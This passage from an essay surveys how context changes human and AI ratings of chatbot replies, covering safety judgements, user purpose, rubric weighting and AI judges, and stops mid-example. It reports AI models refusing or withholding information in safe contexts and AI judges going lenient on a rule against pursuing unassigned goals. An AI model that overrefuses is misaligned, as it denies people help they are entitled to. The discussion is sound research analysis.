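The winner changed most often when the user's message made sense only in light of the previous turn. It changed for 68% of those 40 messages and 35% of the rest. Noise alone would change the winner at most half the time on average, so 68% suggests that listeners really reversed some of the readers' preferences. But with only 40 messages, the plausible range is about 52% to 80%. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listening may change how much it matters whether a reply follows from the previous turn. When explaining their choices, listeners wrote more about the user and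 about help, while readers wrote more about detail.

Longer replies got higher ratings in both text and speech, but the difference was smaller in speech, at 3.5 points per standard deviation compared with 4.9 in text. Listeners can't skim a long reply as readers can. In a smaller follow-up, length made almost no difference when people listened to the earlier conversation as well as the replies. That follow-up used 30 messages and about 45 people, and one of its two groups gave very inconsistent ratings.

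### Where a feature changes sign

Across these comparisons, length raises ratings less on some tasks than on others, and sometimes hardly at all, but it never clearly lowers the average rating. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) also found that people favoured wordier replies in other collections of ratings, including Chatbot Arena, PRISM and MultiPref. It used an AI model to label which of two replies had more of a given trait, then checked how often people had chosen that reply. In MultiPref, experts favoured wordier replies slightly less than non-experts did.

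Preferences about tone were less consistent. Raters in PRISM preferred more polite and less casual language, unlike voters in Chatbot Arena. PRISM's focus on values and controversial topics may explain this difference. But the two datasets also had different raters and used different models to write the replies, and the politeness labels came from an AI model.

Raters' judgments reverse most clearly between datasets for replies that validate what the user says. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that raters often rewarded these replies in Chatbot Arena and in HH-RLHF, where paid workers played the part of users, but often penalised them in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. The paper attributes such differences to each dataset's mix of claims, users and instructions. Any of these could explain the reversal without a change in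 the task, and validating a correct claim is different from validating a false one.

None of these studies shows the same raters rewarding a stylistic feature in one task and penalising it in another. The speech experiment comes closest, but it found a change in which reply won rather than in the effect of a particular feature. Reversals are much easier to produce with a reply's content than with its style. In the coffee-counter example, recommending the pour-over goes from right to wrong if the user can't pay for it.

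Developers have good reason to expect the effects of length and refusals on ratings to vary in size with the kind of conversation, but less reason to expect them to change direction. It is less clear how the effects of tone and caution vary. The tasks in these studies were fairly similar, since nearly all of them involved someone chatting with an assistant. None of the studies compared tasks as different as medical advice and slogan writing, where hedging would be most likely to help in one and hurt in the other.

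## Context in judgements of harm and offence

When people rate safety, the same output can serve very different purposes, a contrast that studies of length and tone mostly lack. A nurse might ask what dose of a sedative would stop a patient's breathing so that she can avoid an accidental overdose. A novelist might want the same answer for a plot, and a poisoner could use it to kill someone. If knowing an output's purpose changes any ratings, it should change safety ratings.

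### The norms of a setting

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. On this theory, each flow of information from one person to another either follows or breaks the norms of its setting, so information isn't simply private or public. Describing a flow means stating who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness follows the norms of medicine. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the doctor breaks those norms, even though the information is the same.

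*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) uses the theory of contextual integrity to study how people share or withhold information in conversation. In its opening example, a woman waiting for citizenship gets a message asking her to call about her application, but the person she reaches is posing as an official. Giving her details to a real official would be fine.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about behaviour in general. They argue that what counts as appropriate depends on the setting and on what a community approves or disapproves of. An assistant for writing fantasy games should be able to describe violence that would be wrong in a kindergarten. People disagree about such cases, but the same person would also apply different standards in different places.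 Some norms, such as how close to stand to someone, can't be put into words precisely, so a rater may need to know the setting as well as the written rules.

This theory fits offence better than harm. Whether a joke is offensive depends largely on the norms of the people who hear it, but those norms don't affect whether instructions for a poison would work. Context matters to harm mainly because it affects what the user is likely to do with the answer.

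### The same request in a safe and an unsafe context

The most direct test is *CASE-Bench*, by Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025). They took 450 requests from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which tests whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. For each request, they wrote one context meant to make an answer safe and another meant to make it unsafe, giving 900 items. They described each context using the parameters of contextual integrity, such as who is asking and why. About 21 people judged each item as safe or unsafe.

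Many safety datasets rely on the majority verdict of only a few raters, which can easily change by chance. If 60% of people consider an item safe, two groups of three raters will reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time, even with the same information. Two groups of 21 will do so 29% of the time. Sun and colleagues chose the number of raters with a power analysis, which calculates how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

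They found that context had a substantial effect on people's judgements, with a p-value below 0.0001 in a z-test. This test compares the difference between two groups with the difference expected by chance. The p-value doesn't show how often the majority changed sides. Each kind of context had about 9,450 ratings, and if the test pooled them as independent judgements, a difference of only three percentage points would be enough for a p-value that low.

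*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) later reused 440 of the 450 requests and described them as seeming harmful but becoming harmless in context. This suggests that the majority judgement changed for many requests, but the paper doesn't give a count, and its description may only reflect how Sun and colleagues designed the contexts.

Sun and colleagues wrote the contexts to pull judgements in opposite directions, so their results show that context can change a safety verdict but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Their design also does not show whether the same change of purpose matters more for some content than for other content. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) tests this by pairing each of two images of a lifting sling with each of two requests. For the image of a visibly damaged sling, reviewers marked a risk label as present when the user wanted to lift a load with that sling, but not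 when the user wanted it for a lesson with no load. For the other image, they marked the label as absent for both requests. The effect of the request therefore depended on the image, which is an interaction.

### How AI judges use the context

Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page compares seven AI judges with the human majority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the majority most often, on 89% of items, and GPT-4o least often, on 78%. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini (81%), so general ability doesn't explain the ranking. Sun and colleagues found that mismatches were especially common for commercial models in safe contexts, presumably because the models were too cautious.

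These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the human majority changed its verdict with the context. An AI judge that ignored the context would give both versions of a request the same verdict, so it would get one of them wrong whenever the majority's verdict changed. If the majority changed its verdict on every request, that judge would score 50%. If the majority changed its verdict on 44% of requests, the judge could score as high as GPT-4o did.

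More recent AI judges seem to use new facts better than new rules. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 of them on sets that included 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. When the judges were given an explanation of the unfamiliar term, their average F1 score rose by 0.06. This score combines how many unsafe prompts they catch with how often their warnings are right. But when Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges mostly kept using their own. An AI judge might therefore take into account that a user is a nurse but fail to apply a rule that allows nurses to have the information.

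### Comments with and without the one before

Research on abusive comments by people is older, and its results seem to conflict. For *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) took 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Three people judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive others away. Three other people did the same after seeing the discussion's title and the comment it replied to. For example, "Great argument!" looks friendly on its own but sarcastic as a reply to a comment that calls someone stupid.

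The verdict changed for only 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic with context and four stopped being toxic.

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, found a much larger effect of context on Reddit. They collected 6,846 pairs of comments in which the parent or the reply contained a word from a list of hate words. Raters labelled each reply, with and without its parent, as hate, neutral or counter-hate (challenging someone else's hate). "Found the short guy!" seemed neutral alone but hateful after a man of average height complained about seating. According to the abstract, judgements changed for most comments, but the published percentages imply about 38%.

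Part of this gap comes from having separate labels for counter-hate and neutral replies. Raters can't easily recognise a reply as counter-hate without seeing the hate it answers, and 55% of the replies labelled counter-hate when the parent was shown were labelled neutral when it wasn't. Merging the two labels lowers the share of changed verdicts to about 21%.

The way the researchers chose the comments explains most of the rest. Almost all random Wikipedia comments are harmless whatever came before them. The following figures, calculated from the published results, also show what happens when those comments are left out:

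| | Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they chose comments | At random | By hate words |
| Verdicts that changed between toxic or hateful and not | 5% of all comments | 21% of all comments |
| The same changes, counting only comments that at least one group called toxic or hateful | 65% | 57% |

Context therefore mattered about equally in both studies for comments that someone found offensive. Only 20 of the Wikipedia comments fall into this group, so the 65% is very uncertain. Still, a developer who reads that context changes 5% of labels could wrongly conclude that it hardly affects the labels for abuse.

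As in the sentence experiments, no second group rated the comments without context, so some of these changes may come only from using new raters. Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected only three judgements per comment in each group. Yu and colleagues collected five, and removed the least reliable raters one by one until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.6, which still leaves plenty of disagreement. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also asked the raters with context whether the parent comment was more or less toxic, because some raters in early trials had ignored it. That question may have made them think harder about toxicity.

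The effect went in the same direction in a larger Wikipedia sample. Raters called 1.5% of 10,000 comments toxic when they saw the parent comment, and 0.6% of another 10,000 when they didn't. As with the film recommendations, raters who knew less were more lenient.

The choice of comments also affects tests of software that detects abuse. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) found that giving the parent comment to Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, may help only on posts whose ratings depend strongly on context. A random sample contains few such posts, so the average result can hide the benefit.

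### Replies judged within a whole conversation

A single parent comment may be too little context for judging an AI reply, because users can reveal a problem over many messages. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and gives five signs of distress in passing. The support workers set a standard for the assistant's reply at turn 21. Depending on the scenario, the assistant had to either mention sources of support or stop the everyday task and address the concern.

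The five signs appeared either together at turn 21 or spread across the conversation. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met it in 68–97% and 59–87% of conversations.

Peart and colleagues tested models, but human raters can make the same mistake. A recipe may answer the latest message well but still be a poor response to a user who has mentioned signs of abuse for an hour. Professionals can miss such patterns too. Peart and colleagues cite a Home Office analysis of domestic homicide reviews, which found six cases where practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together.

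Showing raters everything can also lead them to judge an early reply by facts that came out later. *DailySafe* (2026) tells its AI judge to use only the information available at each turn, so that later evidence can't make an earlier reply unsafe. It also tells the judge not to excuse unsafe advice because of a later correction. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) withholds the conversation history so that a model's earlier replies can't influence the score for the current one. Instead, it gives the judge a description of the user's situation, including the expected outcome, which the model being judged may have had no way to know.

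Facts about the user can change a safety score even when the reply stays the same. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) give the example of advice for getting in shape for a big event, including eating fewer calories. The advice suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

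Their study used replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium or high vulnerability. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored the replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), with or without a profile. These are averages across the three models:

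| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 2.9 | 3.0 |

If the pass mark were 4, the average reply would pass for a user the judge knew nothing about and fail for a highly vulnerable user. The ranking of the models barely changed. GPT-5 was first or tied for first and Claude was last in every row for both kinds of advice, so a comparison between models would not show most of this shift.

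The sizes of these differences are uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's scores against human ratings. In a second study, they added facts to the users' questions, choosing either those that users said they would disclose or those that professionals considered relevant to safety. Neither set fully closed the gap between scores with and without the profile. Developers therefore can't assume that users will tell a chatbot enough to make its advice safe.

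### When the stated purpose may be false

Users can lie about who they are or why they are asking. A poisoner can claim to be a nurse, just as a caller can pose as an immigration official to give someone a good reason to share their personal details. A rater who treats the nurse claim as fact is judging whether a reply is safe for a nurse, but the chatbot usually has to decide whether it is safe for anyone who claims to be one.

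Suppose a helpful answer brings a benefit $B$ if the user is honest and causes harm $H$ if the user is not. If $q$ is the probability that the user is honest, answering does more good than harm when

$$q > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

Answering a request does more good than harm on average only if the probability that the user is honest, $q$, is high enough. If the harm a dishonest user could do is as large as the benefit to an honest one, $q$ has to exceed 50%. If the harm is 50 times as large, $q$ has to exceed 98%. A stated purpose raises $q$ only if honest users are more likely to state it than dishonest ones, and that difference can disappear once people learn which claims get an answer.

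For some content, it makes sense to ignore the stated purpose. According to the project's GitHub page (BriansIDP, *CASE-Bench*), Sun and colleagues did this for one category, labelling all requests about child-related crimes as unsafe regardless of context. Ignoring the purpose makes less sense when the answer is easy to find elsewhere, because refusing then prevents little harm.

Ignoring purpose also harms users, and tests of refusals can miss this harm. *SORRY-Bench* acknowledges that a model that refuses every request would look very safe on its test. Scale Labs warns that when models refuse to help people who defend computer systems, those people respond to attacks more slowly, so the harm goes beyond annoyance at the wording of a refusal.

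Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, measured how much useful information users lose. They took 398 requests that look harmful and gave each a harmless purpose. In one, a user taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media. The researchers used AI models to list the harmless information each user needed, about 18 items on average, and checked how many items the replies covered. Across 14 models, stating the purpose in the request raised average coverage from 24% to 53%, while the average harmfulness score, from another AI judge, rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

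Zheng and colleagues attribute the missing information to models misreading the user's intent, but some of it may be missing because the request was vague. A model that does not refuse to explain how parody accounts work could still leave out what a marketing student needs, just as a general answer about coffee can fail to account for someone's high blood pressure. The 29-point gap therefore probably overstates the effect of excessive caution.

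In longer conversations, some simulated users explained their purpose after the first reply, while others only objected, rephrased the request or made neutral remarks. Replies covered an average of 60% of the items for users who explained and 35% for the others. But explanations raised the average harmfulness score for the worst reply in a conversation from 2.4 to 3.2. The study simulated only honest users, but a dishonest user could send the same explanation and get the same replies.

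*FalseReject* (2025) trains models to handle requests with unclear intent by answering the harmless reading fully, explaining the concern about the harmful one and inviting the user to clarify. Scale Labs suggests that the system should carry proof of a user's authorisation instead of relying on what the user types. For instance, a hospital could check a nurse's login, and raters could then treat the user's role as a fact.

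When nobody can check the user's purpose, raters could judge the same reply twice, first assuming that the user is honest and then that the user is lying. The two ratings would give separate estimates of the reply's benefit and harm, and the developer could then decide how likely a lie has to be before the model should refuse. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) varies the request in a similar way, with benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of each task.

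## Scoring features separately and combining the scores

A developer who collects separate ratings of a reply's benefit and harm still has to decide how much harm a given benefit justifies. Any analytic rating requires a similar decision. If raters score a reply for accuracy, tone and length, the developer has to decide how to combine the three scores into one verdict.

### Adding up the scores

The usual solution is an additive model, which multiplies each criterion score by a weight and adds the results:

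$$U = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

$U$ is the overall score, each $s$ is the score on one criterion, and each $w$ is its weight. The weights determine how much a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. If accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and tone 0.2, one extra point of accuracy makes up for three lost points of tone. This trade-off is the same for a medical answer and a birthday message because the formula has no term for the task.

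Developers can partly fix this by using different weights for each kind of task. But that takes many ratings, and the PRISM results suggest that the weight of a feature such as length varies even between one person's conversations.

An additive model also can't represent an interaction between two features of the same reply. Suppose a joke improves a right answer but makes a wrong one more annoying, and a rater gives these invented scores from 1 to 5:

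| | No joke | Joke |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong answer | 2 | 1 |

The model has to give the joke the same weight in both rows. With a positive weight it puts the two wrong answers in the wrong order, and with a negative weight it does the same to the right ones. A weight of zero makes both pairs ties. To reproduce the table, the formula needs an extra term that multiplies the two features:

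$$U = 2 + 2c - j + 2cj$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and $j$ is 1 for a reply with a joke. A joke lowers the score by one point when $c$ is 0 and raises it by one when $c$ is 1. Adding a term for each pair of features quickly becomes impractical, since twelve features form 66 pairs.

Vetoes cause a similar problem. A reply that recommends a lethal dose of a drug should be rejected, however clear or warm it is. In an additive model, high enough scores on other criteria can make up for a low safety score. A developer can prevent that by giving safety an enormous weight, but then a trivial difference in safety will also outweigh everything else.

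### When the weights choose the winner

Even if an additive model suits the task, a rubric may list the criteria without saying how much each one counts. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, illustrate this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Reply A suggests walking or taking the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Reply B briefly recommends one option. Each reply passes (1) or fails (0) on four criteria:

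| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B | Weights favouring A | Weights favouring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with one set of weights and loses by the same margin with the other. The rubric permits both sets, and the criterion scores don't change. If the two criteria that A passes have a combined weight of $t$, A scores $t$ and B scores $1 - t$, so A wins whenever $t$ is more than a half.

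Knowing the task would help set $t$. A student deciding where to live might want to compare routes and costs, while one who is late for an exam needs a single short answer. If two raters each imagined a different one of these students, they could agree on all eight passes and fails and still choose different winners.

Pan and colleagues propose that a winner is justified only if it wins under every set of weights that the rubric permits. If $x_k$ is A's score minus B's on criterion $k$, and $W$ contains all the permitted sets of weights, A is a justified winner when

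$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

B is a justified winner when the largest possible sum is below zero. In the travel example, the sum ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so there is no justified winner.

The result depends on how much freedom the rubric leaves in weighting the criteria. If it requires only that every criterion have some weight, a single criterion in B's favour could have nearly all of it. A is then a justified winner only if it is at least as good as B on every criterion and better on at least one, a condition called strict dominance.

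Tighter limits on the weights settle more cases. Suppose there are four criteria, each weighted between 0.2 and 0.4. If A wins on three criteria and loses on one, the weights least favourable to A put 0.4 on the criterion it loses and 0.2 on each of the others, and A still leads by 0.6 to 0.4. If A wins on two, ties on one and loses on one, the same approach gives each reply 0.4 from the criteria it wins, so preferring either reply isn't justified.

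AI judges often name a winner when the rubric doesn't support one. Pan and colleagues gave six judges the exact results on each criterion for 1,345 pairs of replies, in which each reply beat the other on at least one criterion. Under the instructions, a judge could name a winner only if it strictly dominated the other reply, so the correct response was to name no winner. When they answered without reasoning first, the judges named a winner in 9% to 81% of the pairs. In all 577 cases where a judge chose the same reply after the order was swapped, that reply had won on more criteria, although the instructions prohibited deciding by majority vote.

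Judges that reasoned first broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 trials. But a judge can't work out by reasoning which weights to use if the rubric omits them. In a separate test, another reasoning model, GPT-6.1-sol, compared 200 pairs of conflicting replies in both orders, using a rubric with no rule for trading one criterion against another. It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 trials, and in 119 of those its answer didn't include the assumptions it had made.

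### One rater's scores and another's choice

Pan and colleagues also applied strict dominance to human scores from MultiPref, a collection in which four people compared each pair of AI replies on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also said which reply they preferred overall. When the researchers used a rater's own criterion scores, that rater had rejected the dominant reply overall in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). When they used the average scores of the other three raters, the result contradicted the original rater's overall choice in 780 of the same cases (28.8%).

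In the 2,175 cases where all the methods produced a winner, a rater's own scores contradicted their overall choice 0.6% of the time. The average of three raters' scores contradicted it 27.1% of the time, and one other rater's scores did so 29.9% of the time, so averaging didn't cause the difference.

A developer can therefore add up one rater's separate scores to recover what that rater prefers, but the total is a weak guide to what other people prefer. This matters because the people who rate a chatbot's replies are usually not the people who will use them.

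The consistency within each person may be less impressive than it looks. Helpfulness means almost the same thing as overall preference. Someone who has already decided that a reply is better may also score it higher on every criterion, and scores that follow from the overall choice are unlikely to contradict it.

Raters also disagree about which reply is better overall, so the 28.8% has to be compared with that baseline. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that overall preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.268. If raters always chose a side, and chose each side equally often, that kappa would mean that two raters contradicted each other on about 37% of pairs. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts who rated each MultiPref pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time.

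These figures aren't directly comparable with the 28.8%, which leaves out ties and pairs where no reply was dominant, because raters should agree more easily on the pairs that remain. Still, another person's overall choice might predict a rater's preference no better than that person's criterion scores do. If so, splitting the judgement into parts doesn't explain why one person's judgement predicts another's poorly. Some raters may have been picturing different tasks, since Zhang and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the MultiPref disagreements they examined at least partly to underspecified requests.

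Pan and colleagues also analysed HUMAINE, a collection that avoids part of this problem because the users themselves did the rating. According to *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), raters chose their own topic and talked to two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns. They then compared the models on task performance, communication style, the flow of the interaction, and trust and safety, and picked an overall winner. They could call a tie on any criterion or overall.

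The 30,425 comparisons that Pan and colleagues used for their final test show what people did when their own criteria conflicted. The following table leaves out overall ties, and its last row comes from subtracting the published counts:

| How the four criteria split | Comparisons | Overall choice went to the model with fewer criteria |
|---|---|---|
| All in one model's favour or tied | 22,437 | 0.9% |
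| Three against one | 723 | 3.9% |
| Two against one, with one tied | 2,002 | 13.1% |

Across these rows, a sum with equal weights would have picked the person's overall winner 98% of the time, mostly in comparisons where the criteria didn't conflict. When the criteria split two against one, about one person in eight sided with the single criterion, so they must have weighted it more heavily or cared about something that wasn't on the list.

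Pan and colleagues tried a version of their rule that allowed extra weight for trust and safety, so the cases where safety alone opposed the other three criteria can be counted separately. People sided with safety in 14 of those 225 cases (6.2%), and with any other lone criterion in 14 of 498 (2.8%). Safety seems to have counted for somewhat more than the other criteria, but it was far from a veto. The counts are small, and people who choose their own topics may seldom see a serious difference in safety.

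### Overall ratings and combined ratings

Raters' overall scores match their combined criterion scores less well when they rate a whole set of texts on a scale than when they only pick the better of two replies. Huynh and colleagues measured the match between human raters' overall and combined scores with Kendall's tau. It was 0.59, 0.66 and 0.68 for three sets of school essays, and 0.53 for AI outputs that followed written instructions. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 would mean that the two kinds of score put 80% of pairs of texts in the same order.

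The essay figures probably understate how well the two kinds of rating can agree, because different people gave the holistic and analytic scores, using different criteria. One holistic rubric included audience awareness, which the analytic scores left out. The analytic raters scored spelling and other conventions, which holistic raters had been told to ignore. Huynh and colleagues used strict dominance to compare the analytic scores because they didn't want to invent weights for criteria that didn't match.

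The instruction-following data don't have those problems. The same three experts gave both kinds of rating, and the criteria matched, yet tau was lower. The method of combining the scores may be the reason. An output's analytic score was the share of yes-or-no questions about it that the experts answered "yes", so every question had the same weight.

Two drafts can get the same combined score even though one is much more useful. For example, a user might ask for a formal email of under 100 words that declines an invitation, thanks the host and suggests another date. One draft does everything except suggest a date, and another does everything except decline. Both meet four of the five requirements and score 80%, but the user can send the first after adding a line, while the second would leave the host expecting a guest.

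Noise in the ratings also lowers tau, and the coarse scale of a few yes-or-no answers may lower it too. The 0.53 therefore doesn't measure how much people's overall judgements depend on unequal weights or interactions, but it shows that even experts who judge the same outputs with both methods can rank them noticeably differently each time.

Combining scores can also make raters look more consistent. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) studied 631 answers by German students to eight questions in economics and medicine. Two to five people scored each answer against a rubric. Their agreement on the total score, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.57 and 0.75, depending on the question. For single criteria, alpha ranged from about zero to perfect agreement. On an economics question about whether to use personalised nudges to save energy,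 raters agreed barely better than chance on whether an answer reached a clear conclusion (0.04), but alpha for their total scores was 0.65.

Baumartz and colleagues take this as a sign that raters agree more on a holistic assessment than on its parts. But nobody gave these answers a holistic rating. The total is the average of the criterion scores, and averaging cancels out some of the raters' errors, just as it does with ratings from several people. The six criteria in the nudging total have an average alpha of about 0.31. If all six measured the same underlying quality with separate errors, the formula for averaging raters predicts an alpha of

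$$\frac{6 \times 0.31}{1 + 5 \times 0.31} = 0.73$$

for the total, which is more than the 0.65 observed. If the criteria measured six unrelated skills, averaging wouldn't raise alpha at all. The real figure falls between these cases, so averaging alone could explain it.

Raters didn't always agree more on totals than on individual criteria, either. For a medical question about breathing problems on Mount Everest, seven criteria had a higher alpha than the total. Some of these covered whether the student had listed a particular diagnosis or treatment, which leaves little room for interpretation. On the same question, alpha was only 0.44 for whether the argument was coherent, which is much more open to interpretation.

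### Why score criteria separately?

Holistic ratings have a weakness that the psychologist Edward Thorndike called a "halo" in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). Army officers had rated their men on traits such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and the scores were more closely correlated than Thorndike thought the traits could be. He concluded that the officers' general impression of each man had influenced every score.

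Raters may not notice the halo effect in themselves. In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two video interviews with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. He acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version mostly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating. Yet they denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings, and some who saw the cold version thought that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

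A friendly tone could raise an AI reply's score for accuracy in the same way. The HUMAINE results are compatible with a strong halo effect. In 78% of comparisons, one model won on at least one criterion and lost on none. If people had judged the four criteria independently, choosing each model 40% of the time and a tie 20%, this would have happened in about 26% of comparisons. Real differences in quality must explain part of the gap, because a better model often does better at several things, but it's impossible to tell how much when only one person rated each conversation.

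Separate boxes on a form don't remove a halo if the same person fills them all in after forming an opinion. A developer could give each criterion to a different rater, or have raters score every reply for accuracy before they score any for tone. A version of this works for AI judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo as the correlation between an essay's criterion scores that remained after allowing for the essay's quality and the strictness of the judge. Asking the judge about each criterion in a separate request cut it by half. (The study found no credible evidence that the AI judges had more halo than trained human raters.)

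Scoring features separately keeps a reply's accuracy from influencing its humour score, but it also hides how the two interact, which may matter to the user. A rater who is asked only about humour can say whether a joke is funny, but not whether it suits a reply that gets the answer wrong.

Another advantage of separate scores is that a formula combines them the same way every time. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed cases where simple weighted sums predicted outcomes better than experts' overall judgements. Even equal weights often did well. In one example, couples' rate of lovemaking minus their rate of arguing predicted how happy they said their marriage was. Dawes argued that people are good at picking out what matters and judging whether more or less of it is better, but bad at combining the information.

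This is a strong argument for adding up scores within a task, but it depends on knowing whether more of each feature makes the output better or worse. More accuracy improves almost any factual answer, whatever its other features. Hedging may help in medical advice and hurt in a slogan, so a single formula for both tasks would always give hedging the wrong sign in one of them. The joke in the invented table causes the same problem within a single task. Dawes also judged predictions against outcomes, such as how well students later did. MultiPref and HUMAINE include only raters' overall preferences for comparison, so they can't show whether a sum of criterion scores would predict a user's success better than those preferences do.

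Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2019) suggest a compromise in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. People who face a large decision, such as whether to buy a company, list the main questions in advance and assess each one separately. They form an overall verdict only after they have all the assessments, using their judgement instead of a formula.

The idea goes back to an interview that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one at a time, then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. By Kahneman's account, the sum of the six scores predicted recruits' performance much better than the army's earlier interviews had, and the delayed overall rating did about as well as the sum.

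Raters of AI output who know the task could take account of the wrong answer behind the joke or the missing refusal in the email if they gave their overall verdict after scoring the separate features. Malaviya and colleagues' raters followed roughly this order. They checked each reply against the user's profile before choosing one, which may partly explain why they agreed more than raters without a profile.

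### One rule at a time or all at once

An AI judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on how many others it is given. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges check 500 exchanges between users and chatbots against a simplified version of 57 rules that OpenAI publishes for its models, either one rule at a time or all together.

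In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replies that it is generally considered safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules, including that one.

This kind of inconsistency became more common as the set of rules grew, from roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of that growth is expected because more checks create more chances for a false alarm. If each separate check wrongly found a violation 1% of the time, two checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 2% of exchanges, and 57 checks would do so in about 44%.

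False alarms of this kind can't explain the whole effect, because Liao and colleagues also compared verdicts on each rule by itself. Depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and they nearly always became more lenient within the full set. Many of the largest changes involved rules about style, such as being concise or warm. But all six judges became more lenient about a rule against a model pursuing objectives beyond those it was given.

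A more lenient verdict isn't always a mistake, because one rule can affect how a judge should interpret another. In an example on Liao and colleagues' project page, a user who feels slightly drunk asks whether to take the wheel from a much drunker driver, and the chatbot says yes. A judge that checked only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour decided that the chatbot had broken it. Given all the rules, the same judge decided that the chatbot was encouraging safe behaviour. Both verdicts have some merit, although the best advice would be for neither person to drive.

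The judges had no trouble combining their verdicts. When they had to judge every rule before giving an overall answer, that answer almost always matched their verdicts on the rules. Their judgments of the individual rules did change. Pan and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-6.1-sol read 23 MultiPref pairs for which all four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. It named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials, even though its instructions allowed this only when one response strictly dominated the other. Each time, it had scored the criteria differently from the human raters, then applied the rule correctly to its own scores.

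Liao and colleagues had no correct verdicts to compare with, but Huynh and colleagues' data on instruction following include human answers that can serve as the standard. When GPT-4o answered the yes-or-no questions about each output in separate requests, its answers had a tau of 0.46 with the experts' answers. When it answered them all at once, tau fell to 0.17, and it leaned heavily towards "yes", meaning that the output had met the requirement. Llama 3.1, the other judge in the study, showed almost the same drop. The difference was much smaller for the school essays, and on a few criteria GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more when it scored all the criteria together.

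## Writing criteria for the task at hand

In the instruction-following data, experts judged each output by answering yes-or-no questions specific to its instruction. A developer can also account for context this way, by asking someone who knows the task to write criteria for it instead of telling every rater what the output is for.

### One reply under two criteria

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his wife has chest pain and a numb left arm, and asks what to do. The chatbot replies: "Help her sit down and rest. If she isn't allergic to aspirin, she can chew one. Then ring an ambulance."

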